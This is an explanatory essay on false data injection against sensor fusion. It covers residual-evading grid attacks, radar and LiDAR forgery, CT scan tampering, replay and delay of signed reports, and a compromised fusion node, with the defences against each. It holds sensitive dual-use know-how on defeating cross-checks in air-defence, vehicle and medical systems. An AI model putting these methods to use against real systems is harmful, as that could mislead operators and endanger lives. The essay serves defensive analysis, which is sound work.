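Power companies use this test to find bad readings when they estimate the state of an electricity grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how a forger can get past it. Suppose the forger adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses them so that

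a = Hc

for some change of state c. The readings become z + Hc. Putting these into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, because (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc is simply c. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which are exactly the old ones. The estimate has moved by c and the test result has not changed at all. As *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) puts it, the chance of detection is then no greater than the rate of false alarms.

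The forged readings are the ones that uncompromised sensors would have produced if the true state had been x + c, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases from the data alone. A more sensitive threshold would only produce more false alarms. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) notes that c is arbitrary, so the forger can move the estimate as far as they like.

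The forger must know H and be able to change every reading for which Hc is not zero. Keeping H secret gives only limited protection, because a forger may be able to learn it from recorded measurements, the problem the 2020 study addresses. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) finds that residual tests can also fail on the nonlinear equations for alternating-current grids, when the false readings satisfy those equations.

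### Three sensors and a shift of six

The smallest useful example has three equally precise sensors measuring the same number, so the least-squares estimate is the average of their readings. The table ignores noise and shows what happens when a forger adds 6 to one, two or all three readings.

| Sensors shifted | Change in the estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 4, −2, −2 | 24 |
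| Two | 4 | 2, 2, −4 | 24 |
| Three | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When one sensor's reading is shifted, the test works as intended. The forged reading has the largest residual, and removing it leaves the operator with two genuine readings.

With two sensors shifted, the sum of squared residuals is again 24, so the alarm is just as strong, but the unaltered sensor now has the largest residual. An operator who follows the usual practice of removing the worst reading discards the only true one. The two forged readings that remain agree perfectly, so the residuals fall to zero and the operator may well believe they have dealt with an attack, although the estimate is now wrong by the full 6.

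With all three shifted, the forger has achieved a = Hc and the test does not respond.

Noise can also hide a small shift. If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of about 6 produces a false alarm 5% of the time. Shifting one sensor by 2 adds only about 2.7 to the expected sum of squares, so the sum will often stay under the threshold. But the shift moves the estimate by less than 0.7, so the test limits the damage a forger with one sensor can do even when it doesn't raise an alarm.

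### Detecting a forgery and identifying the forged sensor

The example shows that detecting a forgery is easier than identifying which sensor it came from. The limits on both depend on s, the smallest number of sensors whose readings could change when the true state changes. In the example s is 3, because any change in the true number changes all three readings.

A forger has to change at least s readings to make one state look like another without leaving an inconsistency. Without noise, the test therefore detects any forgery that changes fewer than s readings. Changing only half of s is enough to keep the operator from identifying the false sensors. If s is 4 and the forger changes two of the four readings that distinguish one state from another, two sensors support the true state and two support the false one, and the operator can't tell from the data which pair is false.

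Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove the general version for systems that change over time according to a known linear rule. The true state can always be recovered despite q corrupted sensors if and only if, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors would each give different readings at some point in the series. Because 2q must therefore be less than the total number of sensors, the system can tolerate at most one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and at most two out of five.

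They also prove that almost all systems reach this maximum, where "almost all" is a technical term covering matrices whose entries have no special pattern. Real sensors do have patterns, and an important one is that the camera can't measure distance, so the result may not apply to them.

Suppose a real aircraft is where the false one was, 15 km east of Radar A. The forger in Radar A moves the reported position along the camera's line of sight, to twice the true distance from the camera and twice the true altitude. Radar A now reports a distance of 18.0 km and a bearing of 56°. From the camera, the true and false positions both lie due north, 17° above the horizon. The camera's reading therefore fits both Radar A's false report and Radar B's correct one, which puts the aircraft 25.0 km from Radar B on a bearing of 37°. If Radar A were right, Radar B would have measured 33.5 km and 27°.

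Only one of the three sources is forged, but a majority vote can't identify it. The change of position affects the readings of two sources, so s is 2, which is enough to detect one forged source but not to tell which it is. Waiting may not help, because a false aircraft flying twice as fast at twice the distance stays on the camera's line of sight. Ordinary knowledge about aircraft might help more, because the false one would have to fly at 400 metres per second, faster than sound, and be twice as long as the real one to match its image.

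An auditor can look for such weaknesses by moving an imaginary aircraft around the covered area and noting which sources would register the change. This is practical when there are only a few sensors. Fawzi and colleagues point out that, for large systems, calculating exactly how many corrupted sensors the system can tolerate is computationally hard.

Their proof also assumes that the sensors have no noise apart from the attack, that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, and that the rule of motion is known. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for aircraft, because their pilots can turn.

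Marzullo's method has similar limits, although it guarantees less. It returns a range for the true value without identifying which sensors are wrong. As Ivanov and colleagues summarise his results, if f is less than a third of n, rounded up, the combined interval is no wider than some correct sensor's interval. If f is less than half of n, rounded up, it is no wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be corrupted. Beyond that, the interval can be arbitrarily wide and may miss the true value. With five sensors, the stronger guarantee holds for up to one wrong sensor and the weaker one for up to two.

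Sensors that no one has tampered with also fail sometimes, so forged data can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that if two sensors' intervals do not overlap, at least one of them is wrong. One such disagreement doesn't prove an attack. A satellite positioning receiver, for instance, may give bad readings in a tunnel and recover on its own.

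Park and colleagues allow each sensor a set number of wrong readings in any period of a given length, and treat it as attacked only if it exceeds that number. An attacker can therefore send some false readings undetected by staying within this allowance. They accept this, but limit the harm by combining the estimates from a whole period instead of trusting the latest one. The size of the allowance matters in a surveillance system, since a forger may need only a few false readings if they come at the right moment.

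### Experiments on self-driving cars

Most public experiments on deceiving several sensors at once use self-driving cars. The sensors are usually a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. On one car, the two have almost the same line of sight, so the weakness in the aircraft example affects them too.

Researchers at Duke University and their colleagues described a "frustum attack" on camera and LiDAR fusion in a 2022 study. The attack moves a cluster of LiDAR points nearer to or farther from the car carrying the sensors, but keeps it inside the same frustum, the widening block of space covered by one patch of the camera's image. The camera still shows a vehicle in that direction, so it appears to confirm the false distance.

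In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues then asked how much an attacker could do with far less knowledge. They assumed malicious software inside the LiDAR alone. It can change the distances in the LiDAR's data but not the angles, has no access to the camera or the car's computer, and may lack information about where on the car the LiDAR is mounted. They ran five attacks against four designs, using recordings of 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, two public collections of driving data.

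The next table gives their results for two of the attacks. One adds a fake object in front of the car, and the other shifts a real object along the line of sight. Each cell shows the percentage of scenes in which the attack increased the danger the car registered, first for KITTI and then for nuScenes.

| Design | Invented object | Shifted object |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97, 100 | 65, 67 |
| Camera and LiDAR combined | 56, 36 | 60, 57 |
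| Combined, with a disagreement monitor | 25, 22 | 35, 41 |
| Separate tracks, compared in three dimensions | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |

Adding a camera cut the success rate of the attack that invented an object by roughly half or more. With the same number of sensors, it did very little against the attack that shifted an object's apparent position, because the false data didn't conflict with the camera image.

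The disagreement monitor keeps a separate score for how well each sensor supports a track, and flags the track if the scores drift apart. It helped, but a shifted object was often still consistent with both sensors' data. The last design needs no extra sensor, and did much better because it also estimates distance from the camera image, which the earlier designs did not do. Software can estimate this roughly from clues such as an object's apparent size. Each sensor then has its own three-dimensional track, and a false distance in one track conflicts with the other.

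The same defences made the system more likely to lose real objects. When the malicious software erased a real object from the LiDAR data in the KITTI scenes, the ordinary combined design missed only 0.06 more tracks per frame than usual, because the camera still detected the object. The increase was 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with separate tracks, because both defences treat an object that only one sensor reports as a fake and drop it. As Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge, neither defence can tell an object added to one sensor's data from an object removed from the other's. A military designer who copied these defences unchanged might make it easier to hide an aircraft. The safety figures in the table count only false danger, so they leave out false safety of this kind.

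The study also found that the combined designs relied on the two sensors unequally. Errors of half a metre in the LiDAR detections badly degraded one tracking program, while errors of 100 pixels in the camera detections made little difference, so a forger who could choose between the sensors would attack the LiDAR.

The malicious software partly made up for its limited knowledge. It could work out the LiDAR's height from the points that hit the road. Its own object detection was poor, with a true positive rate of 57%, but it did not need to detect every object in the scene. By following objects over several frames and waiting for a favourable case, it chose a real object as its target about 95% of the time.

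In another attack, which required even less understanding, the attacker recorded the LiDAR data and played it back in reverse. Because cars mostly drive in straight lines, the reversed objects often overlapped with what the camera showed. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, with camera and LiDAR combined, the attack made the car crash into a stopped vehicle.

### Forging two sensors at once

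Those attacks each falsified one sensor. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to make a camera and a LiDAR detect the same nonexistent object. In their proposed attack, someone at the roadside would use an infrared laser to project a false image for the camera and a second device to inject matching points into the LiDAR.

They edited recorded data instead of building either device, pasting a picture of a car or a pedestrian into the camera image and adding a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. They did this in 400 KITTI scenes, half with a false car and half with a false pedestrian, each 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detection software accepted 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

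The result shows that software can accept a false object when the false data is already in place and correctly aligned. It gives little evidence of how hard it would be to put the data there. A real attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car and make both signals arrive within the same processing cycle, which lasts about a tenth of a second on the LiDAR used for KITTI. The attacker would also need a good estimate of how the camera and LiDAR line up. Sunlight, road surfaces and sensor noise could each spoil the match. Khan and Hasan list most of these difficulties and leave the physical test to future work.

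Another problem with reading the 85.5% as a measure of coordination is that the paper reports no comparison in which only the LiDAR data was false. Its detector, PointPillars, is the same one that Hallyburton and colleagues ran on LiDAR data alone. Khan and Hasan describe a version that adds camera information to each LiDAR point, but without the comparison nobody can tell how much the false camera image contributed, and the false points alone may have been enough.

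The same two researchers and a colleague surveyed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars in *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). They found that most dealt with a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited. They say a simulated attack on camera and LiDAR together confirms "a practical and significant threat". The threat may be significant, but a simulation that assumes the attacker has already done the physical work cannot show that it is practical.

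### From cars to radars on separate hills

Forged data is harder to keep consistent when the sensors are farther apart. If a car's camera sits one metre to the side of its LiDAR, and a forger moves an object along the LiDAR's line of sight from 20 metres away to 40, the object's direction from the camera changes by only 1.4°, which a program may treat as error. If a forger in Radar A moves the aircraft along that radar's line of sight from 15 km away to 30, its bearing from Radar B changes by 19°. The frustum attack works on cars largely because their sensors are so close together.

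Using different kinds of sensor also helps. A radar measures closing speed directly, an infrared camera registers heat, and a radio receiver picks up transmissions. An outside forger needs separate equipment for each, whereas a person on a motorway bridge can be in view of every sensor on a passing car. Khan and colleagues left drones out of their survey partly because drones' sensors and software differ so much from those of cars. Findings about cars should be applied to air defence with the same caution.

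Other differences favour the forger. The coverage of sensors that are far apart may overlap only partly, which leaves more areas that only one sensor can see. A long-range infrared camera often has a narrow field of view and relies on radar data to point it. If that data is forged, the camera may be pointing the wrong way when a real aircraft arrives. A state that plans to deceive an air defence network can also prepare for years and test its methods on captured or purchased equipment.

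Distance also offers no protection if the radars share a supplier or update server through which an intruder can reach both.

The percentages from the driving studies describe particular programs on particular recordings, so applying them to a military system would be a mistake. But each attack worked because the uncompromised sensor did not measure what the forger had changed, and a designer can check any system for that weakness.

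### Decoys on the battlefield

Armies already deceive several sensors at once, mostly with physical decoys rather than false signals. The sensors report a decoy accurately, but it has to pass the same cross-checks as forged data.

A wooden rocket launcher in a field is in one place, so every camera and radar that detects it gives the same location, and nobody has to calculate bearings or synchronise signals. The builder still has to make the object look right to each kind of sensor.

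Sometimes a decoy has to fool only one kind of sensor. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden Ukrainian decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had filmed the decoys and passed on their positions. A heat sensor might have detected no engine heat, but a real launcher that has been parked for hours also has a cold engine.

Russia has used airborne decoys on a larger scale. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine. Some of these drones carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that sends radar waves back the way they came, so that a small, cheap aircraft returns the echo of a larger one. Two radars would give matching readings for such a drone, but neither measures whether it carries explosives, which is what the defenders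 need to know.

Decoys therefore show that it can be easy to make separate sensors agree on something false when a real object is present. Inventing an aircraft in an empty sky may not be as easy, because the forger must create everything a real aircraft would have supplied. An adversary who can fly something real may find it easier to fool two radars with a plywood drone carrying a reflector.

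## False data on the datalink

A forger on the datalink alters sensor reports in transit, after the sensors have measured the sky correctly, and so doesn't need a transmitter or a decoy. The forger's position along the link determines which comparisons still expose the change.

### One cable, a gateway, or the line to the command post

A forger who controls only the cable from Radar A can falsify the same data as one inside the radar, so the residual test and other comparisons between sources work equally well in both cases and have the same gaps.

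Links that carry data from several sources often run through a gateway, a device that collects the data and forwards it over one line. In the earlier example of the false aircraft, a forger who controlled the gateway could read all three sensors' reports before forwarding any of them, then rewrite them to match one another.

A forger on the line from the fusion node to the command post alters finished tracks. The staff at the node still see a correct picture, so someone has to compare it with the command post's picture to expose the change. This part of the link can also produce false data without a forger, as in June 1980, when a communications fault at NORAD sent command posts counts of missiles that no sensor had detected.

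The table shows which comparisons would expose the false aircraft, assuming that the forger controls nothing else and the direct readout has its own route.

| Comparison | Radar A's cable | Gateway for all three sensors | Line to command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A with Radar B or the camera, at the node | Yes | No | No |
| Radar site's log with the node's input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Node's track list with the command post's picture | No | No | Yes |
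| Direct readout of the camera with the command post's picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing logs helps only if it happens before someone acts on the false track. A radar site can speed up the comparison by sending a hash of its reports over a separate line every few seconds. A hash is a short number calculated from the data, so even a slow line can carry it, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash.

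### Altered scans in a hospital

An early demonstration of this kind of forgery took place in a hospital, where a CT scanner sends its three-dimensional images over the network to a central archive for radiologists to retrieve. During a security test reported in *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues secretly connected a device to a working scanner, then intercepted and altered its scans. Their software cuts a small block out of a scan, uses a neural network to fill it with realistic tissue, with or without a tumour, and pastes it back.

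In a separate trial, three radiologists diagnosed 100 scans, 70 of which this software had altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had cancer added, and declared 94% of the patients whose scans had cancer removed healthy. After the researchers told them about the attack, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer. A computer program for lung cancer screening misdiagnosed every altered scan.

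The trial had only three readers and covered one disease, but the effect was large. The warning helped much more with added tumours than with removed ones, probably because an added tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine. Altered scans would be far rarer in an ordinary hospital, so a radiologist there would have less reason to doubt any given scan.

*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares programs for recognising altered scans. Such programs depend on traces of editing, and a better image generator may leave fewer. Signing the scan before it leaves the scanner is a sounder defence against interception, because the check doesn't depend on how realistic the tissue looks. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports digital signatures, but they protect a scan only if the scanner adds them and the receiving software checks them.

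### What encryption and signatures prevent

Designers can protect a datalink in several ways, each of which prevents something different.

| Protection | What it prevents or reveals | What an intruder may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading the reports | Resend recorded reports or, with some methods, alter them unread |
| Message authentication | Altering or inventing reports without the key | Resend, delay or block genuine reports |
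| Sequence numbers | Resent, reordered or missing reports | Delay the whole stream |
| Trusted timestamps | Old reports presented as current | Falsify the clocks |

Encryption helps indirectly against fabrication because a forger who can't read the other sensors' latest reports will find it harder to match them. It does not by itself prove who sent a message.

Message authentication helps a receiver detect forged or altered reports. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code matches the message. In the simplest version, both use the same key, so anyone who can check a report can also forge one. If Radar A, Radar B and the camera all use that key, an intruder who extracts it from the camera can send reports that appear to come from either radar. The key is then a component shared by all three sensors, although no sensor data passes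 through it.

Digital signatures avoid this problem because each sensor signs with its own private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that cannot create one. The signature has to cover the sequence number and timestamp as well as the reading, or an intruder could attach a new sequence number and timestamp to an old reading.

A report with a valid signature can still be false. A working radar that tracks a decoy as an aircraft will sign that report, and a radar with compromised software will sign a fabricated one.

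### Where the signing happens

If the gateway signs on behalf of the three sensors, the signature protects the reports only from the gateway onwards. Someone who controls the gateway can rewrite all the reports and sign the result. If each sensor signs its own reports, the gateway can still block or delay them, but it cannot change them without the fusion node detecting it. In the dependency map, an intruder must then control three components instead of one to falsify all three sensors' reports, provided that no single person or server can obtain all the keys.

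Gateways often convert reports from one format to another, which invalidates the sensor's signature. If the gateway checks the old signature and adds a new one, a compromised gateway can again forge any report that passes through it. Forwarding the original signed report with the converted one avoids this, as long as the fusion node compares the two.

Even a signature made inside the sensor protects the data only after signing. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who controls a vehicle can modify its data before the software wraps it in a protected message. Signing close to the antenna or lens leaves less software in which this can happen. Running the perception software in secure hardware may also help, though the researchers consider this difficult to deploy and vulnerable to attacks that exploit information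 leaking from the hardware.

### When only some links can be protected

In some networks, each sensor sends its estimate to its neighbours instead of to a central fusion node. Protecting every link in such a network may be too expensive. In *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks*, Huang, Polycarpou and colleagues (2025) study what an attacker could achieve by altering the data on only some of the links.

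In their model, sensor i compares its own measurement yᵢ with the estimate x̂ⱼ it receives from sensor j. The residual is

yᵢ − Cᵢx̂ⱼ,

where Cᵢ converts the estimate into the reading that sensor i should produce. If the attacker adds a false amount a to the estimate, the residual changes by −Cᵢa. There is no change at all if Cᵢa = 0, which means that the false amount affects only something sensor i does not measure, such as distance in the case of a camera.

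The attacker must also keep the deception hidden as it spreads, because the corrupted sensor passes its new estimate to other neighbours over links the attacker has not touched. Huang and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which the error can grow without limit while every residual keeps its normal statistics. They assume the attacker knows every parameter of the system and can listen to every link.

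In the first defence, each sensor compares its whole estimate with its neighbours' estimates, including the parts it does not measure itself. This provably closes most of the gaps. The second defence, for the remaining gaps, encodes the data with a matrix that changes over time, and a procedure selects the links that need it. Where the equipment can run it, ordinary message authentication on those links should also keep out an attacker without the keys. The proofs apply to linear systems, and the tests were numerical simulations, so the procedure is better suited to ranking links for protection than to certifying a radar network.

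### Genuine data at the wrong time

The gateway could record ten minutes of reports about a real aircraft on Monday and send them again on Tuesday. The distances, bearings and echo strengths would all match, because a real aircraft produced them. The forger wouldn't have to calculate anything or even know where the radars are. Replaying a recording of an empty sky could also hide an aircraft.

When an attacker replays recorded reports, their signatures are still valid. Sequence numbers will expose the replay if the fusion node stores the last number it accepted from each sensor and keeps it through a restart. They will not expose a gateway that delays every report by five seconds but forwards them in order. By the time such a report arrives, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second is a kilometre from its reported position.

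In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) delayed genuine camera and LiDAR recordings by up to five frames and measured how much this harmed programs that combine data from the two sensors. The next table shows the effect of a one-frame delay on two programs that detect cars. The score, mean average precision, has a maximum of 100 and falls when a program misses real objects or reports false ones.

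| Sensor delayed by one frame | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | 9.7 | 9.6 |

The fall from 84.1 to 9.7 probably overstates how many cars the program failed to notice. KITTI's usual scoring accepts a detected car only if its outline overlaps the real one by at least 70%. One frame lasts about a tenth of a second, in which a car approaching at 10 metres per second moves one metre. Shifting a four-metre outline by one metre reduces the overlap to 60%, so a car detected one metre out of place counts as a miss. An error of that size would still matter to a vehicle that has to brake.

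A third program, which follows cars over time, depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames cut the program's tracking accuracy from 82.1 to 22.1. When the researchers delayed both sensors by five frames, accuracy was still 80.9, but with random delays of up to five frames on each sensor it fell to 32.4. The program could handle old data if both sensors were equally delayed, but comparing the sensors cannot reveal an equal delay.

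The researchers then tried the attack on a small network in which three Raspberry Pi computers stood in for the camera, the LiDAR and the fusion node. When they added five seconds to the timestamps of some LiDAR messages, the fusion node paired those messages with the wrong camera images. In a simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system, they replayed old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming vehicle and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

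Shahriar and colleagues did not test a physical vehicle, and they note that irregular delays on a real network could make the attack less precise. The attacker also needs access to the vehicle's internal network and detailed knowledge of it. Still, the experiments show why checking content is not enough. They observe that existing defences look for objects that move implausibly or do not belong in the scene, and an old but genuine scan contains neither.

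### The clock as a shared component

The study recommends signed timestamps from hardware clocks, together with sequence numbers that only increase. But the sensors usually set their clocks from a shared time service. The vehicle networks in the study use a protocol that distributes time from a master clock and has no built-in cryptographic authentication. Someone who impersonates that clock can make the sensors sign the wrong time without tampering with them or having their keys.

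Combining several time sources, as Shahriar and colleagues suggest, makes the time harder to falsify. Each site can also keep a clock that the network cannot reset. A good quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million gains or loses less than a tenth of a second a day. It would therefore expose a sudden jump of one second, but not a false time signal that shifted no faster than the clock drifts.

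The fusion node can also check that a report is recent without sharing a clock with the sensor. It sends the sensor a random number, and the sensor includes that number in its next signed report. The sensor cannot have signed the report before the node sent the number, so the report's maximum age is the time since then on the node's own clock. This check exposes a gateway that delays or replays reports, but not a compromised sensor that puts a new signature on old data.

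### False reports from participants with valid keys

Research on collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data to see around obstacles, addresses attackers who hold valid keys. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls one vehicle in the group, with full access to its software and its own copy of the perception program. Each cycle lasts about a tenth of a second, so the attacker cannot wait for the others' latest data and instead prepares each forgery from the previous cycle's data.

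The tests covered 300 simulated scenarios for adding fake objects and 300 for erasing real ones, each with three to five connected vehicles. The attacks' success rate depended heavily on what data the vehicles shared.

| Data shared | Invented object | Erased object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

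When vehicles share finished detections, a forger can add a false object but can hardly remove a real one, because the other vehicles still report it. If they instead share data from an earlier stage of processing, forged data can change how the program interprets the other vehicles' data. A designer who sends raw radar data to a central node to improve accuracy should consider whether one compromised radar could erase an aircraft that the others detect.

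To expose such forgeries, each vehicle in the study maps which areas around it are free, occupied or unknown. An alarm goes off when an object appears in an area that another vehicle has marked as free, or when the combined picture shows nothing in an area marked as occupied. The map needs the "unknown" category because a vehicle that doesn't report an object may have no view of it. A radar network needs the same distinction, so each radar should also report the areas it cannot cover.

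Zhang and colleagues report that the method detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false positive rate below 3%. In the detailed results on simulated data, the true positive rate was about 80% for invented objects but only about 40% for erased ones, so the 91.5% figure is a poor guide to how well the method detects erased objects. The method also needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the affected area.

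### Learning whom to trust

Comparing maps can reveal a conflict without showing which participant caused it. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* approaches this by keeping a running estimate of how far to trust each vehicle or roadside sensor. The estimate is

trust = α / (α + β),

where α measures the evidence in the participant's favour and β the evidence against it. Detecting an object that trusted participants also detect adds to α. Missing an object that should have been in view adds to β, and the designer can give such contradictions extra weight.

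Suppose a participant starts with α = β = 1, and each agreement adds 1 to α while each contradiction adds 3 to β. After ten agreements its trust is 11/12, or 0.92, and three contradictions then reduce it to 11/21, or 0.52. But after a thousand agreements, the same three contradictions would only reduce it to 0.99. An insider could exploit this by reporting honestly for months before sending false data. To limit how much trust a participant can build up, the study lets trust drift back towards its starting value.

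The tests used simulated road junctions with four participants. When one of them reported invented objects, the method removed 94% of the error that the attack had added to the combined picture. With two of the four compromised, it removed 76%. When one participant concealed two real objects, the combined picture hardly changed because the others could see them. The method still identified the compromised participant.

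Those results depend on overlapping fields of view, and the study acknowledges that the method is ineffective where few participants cover an area. It may also fail if several compromised participants report the same false object, because their agreement can lower the trust in an honest one. Each participant also calculates its own field of view, so a forger could misreport what its sensor can see. The study did not test this, and it assumes that the fusion node is trustworthy.

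### Small shifts of real objects

An insider may do better by slightly changing a real object's reported position than by inventing an object. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the reported position of a nearby vehicle by no more than half a metre per frame. Each shift was small enough to pass as ordinary error, but over many frames the shifts could cause the tracking software to register a false lane change.

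In simulated driving, shifting a vehicle's reported position towards the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Shifting the reported position of a vehicle that was actually approaching away from the lane increased the risk of collision in 40%. Existing defences, including the free-space maps and MATE, detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. The maps, for example, ignore conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, because data from uncompromised vehicles also differs slightly.

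The researchers' own defence looks for anomalies around the objects that matter most to the driving decision. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every frame, a system running at ten frames per second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, so it would need another rule to decide when to act on an alarm.

According to the study, forgers on the road may avoid blind spots, even though no honest vehicle can contradict them there. Blind spots tend to be far from the victim, so false objects in them seldom affect its driving. Defenders may lose this advantage in air defence, because the first warning of an attack comes from the outer edge of coverage, which perhaps only one radar covers.

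Small shifts are a problem for radar networks too. At 100 km, a bearing error of a tenth of a degree displaces an aircraft by about 175 metres. If a fusion node has to tolerate errors of that size, an insider can shift a reported position by the same amount without the node rejecting it. A shift that small hardly matters for early warning, but it could matter a great deal to a weapon that relies on the same track.

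## False data from the fusion node, and what an AI running it could do

A forger at the fusion node receives every genuine report, runs the tests that check those reports, and determines what everyone downstream sees. By contrast, a forger inside Radar A has to guess what Radar B and the camera are reporting, and one on a gateway can read and rewrite all three sets of reports but must still get them past the node's tests. How much a cross-check can achieve against a forger at the node depends on how much of the node's output the forger controls.

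### From the track to the sensors' aim

Suppose the node shows the false aircraft from the earlier example, 15 km east of Radar A, and a careful operator decides to verify it.

If the forger can write tracks but nothing else, the operator can expose a false track from the console. The operator can open the radar plots and camera data in the node's software and see that Radar A, Radar B and the camera detected nothing at the track's position.

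A forger may also control the data behind those views. The window labelled "Radar A" then shows whatever the node supplies, and the forger has to fill it with believable readings. This is mostly a matter of calculation. The forger chooses a false position and motion, x′, and gives each sensor i the reading

zᵢ = hᵢ(x′) + eᵢ,

where hᵢ converts the false state into that sensor's reading, and eᵢ is noise copied from the sensor's past reports. The residuals look normal, even if someone recalculates them with other software from the data the node provides. An operator who opens all three views finds three confirmations. Only data that has not passed through the node can contradict them, such as a direct readout, the log at a sensor site or a telephone call to the radar crew.

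Some nodes also control where sensors point. A forger who controls the pointing can make even a direct readout misleading. To hide a real aircraft, the forger never points the camera at it, so the direct readout shows a genuine picture of another part of the sky. To keep an invented aircraft from being exposed, the forger can keep the camera busy with another task.

The table shows which checks still work against the false aircraft, assuming that the direct readouts use separate equipment and that the operator looks at them.

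| What the forger controls | Sensor views in the node's software | Direct readout of the camera | Direct readout of a rotating radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track only | Expose it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Track and sensor views | Confirm it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Track, sensor views and camera's aim | Confirm it | Exposes it only if someone else can aim the camera | Exposes it |

The rotating radar is useful in the last row because it sweeps the whole sky regardless of what the node requests. A camera with a 3° view has 120 directions to check around the horizon, so it is a poor substitute when the operator doesn't know where to look. An operator who points it in a random direction every five seconds will take ten minutes on average to point it towards a hidden aircraft, which will have flown 120 km by then. An invented aircraft is easier to check because the false track gives the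 direction.

### What the forger still cannot control

The false aircraft is flying west at 200 metres per second, so it should pass over Radar A after 75 seconds. The crew there would probably hear a real aircraft at an altitude of 3 km, so the forger has to turn the false one away or make it disappear before it arrives. A track that ends in midair may itself arouse suspicion. A fighter pilot sent to intercept the aircraft would see nothing there, and a missile that relies on its own radar or heat sensor would not detect a target.

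However, the physical consequences of an attack, or their absence, may reveal false data too late to be useful. A commander who intends to shoot down a bomber before it attacks will not wait to see whether bombs fall, even if the bomber is invented. If the data hide a real bomber, an explosion may be the first sign that they are false.

Other people also receive information by routes that the node does not control. Civil air traffic controllers and neighbouring countries, for example, have their own radars. If the forger sends the false picture to the radar sites as well, their crews may telephone to ask why they can't find the aircraft it shows. If the forger sends the sites a different picture from the one at the command post, the deception fails as soon as the sites and the command post compare pictures.

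Signed reports restrict a forger at the fusion node as they do one at a gateway, provided that the node does not hold the sensors' private keys. Someone outside the node can ask for the signed reports behind a track and check them with the sensors' public keys. The radar should also sign a report when a sweep finds nothing. Otherwise, an auditor can't distinguish an empty sky from a report that the node withheld. The signatures don't help if only the node's software checks them.

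All these limits become stronger with time. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 5% chance that somebody with independent knowledge contradicts the false picture. If the minutes are independent, the chance that the deception survives for t minutes is

0.95ᵗ.

If a false aircraft has a 5% chance of being detected each minute, its chance of going undetected is 90% over two minutes, 60% over ten and 5% over an hour. The 5% per minute is an invented figure, and in practice it would rise as the false aircraft attracted more attention. But a forger who needs only two minutes, long enough for an operator to authorise a shot, is much less likely to be caught than one who wants to mislead a headquarters all day.

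### How much data passes through Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System is probably the best-documented command system that brings together data from many sources. The government owns it and the software company Palantir develops it, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown significantly, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

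Before Maven, analysts might consult several disconnected systems and printouts from terminals in different places. Maven replaced these with a single map on which users can switch between drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said targeting used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. The old arrangement was slow, but it let analysts compare data that had not all passed through the same software.

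The same Maven interface lets a user examine a target, order a strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds. An intruder with full control of the platform might therefore be able to falsify the target, the views an analyst opens to verify it, and the evidence of what the strike hit. No public evidence suggests that anyone has had such control, and a drone's crew would still have their own video.

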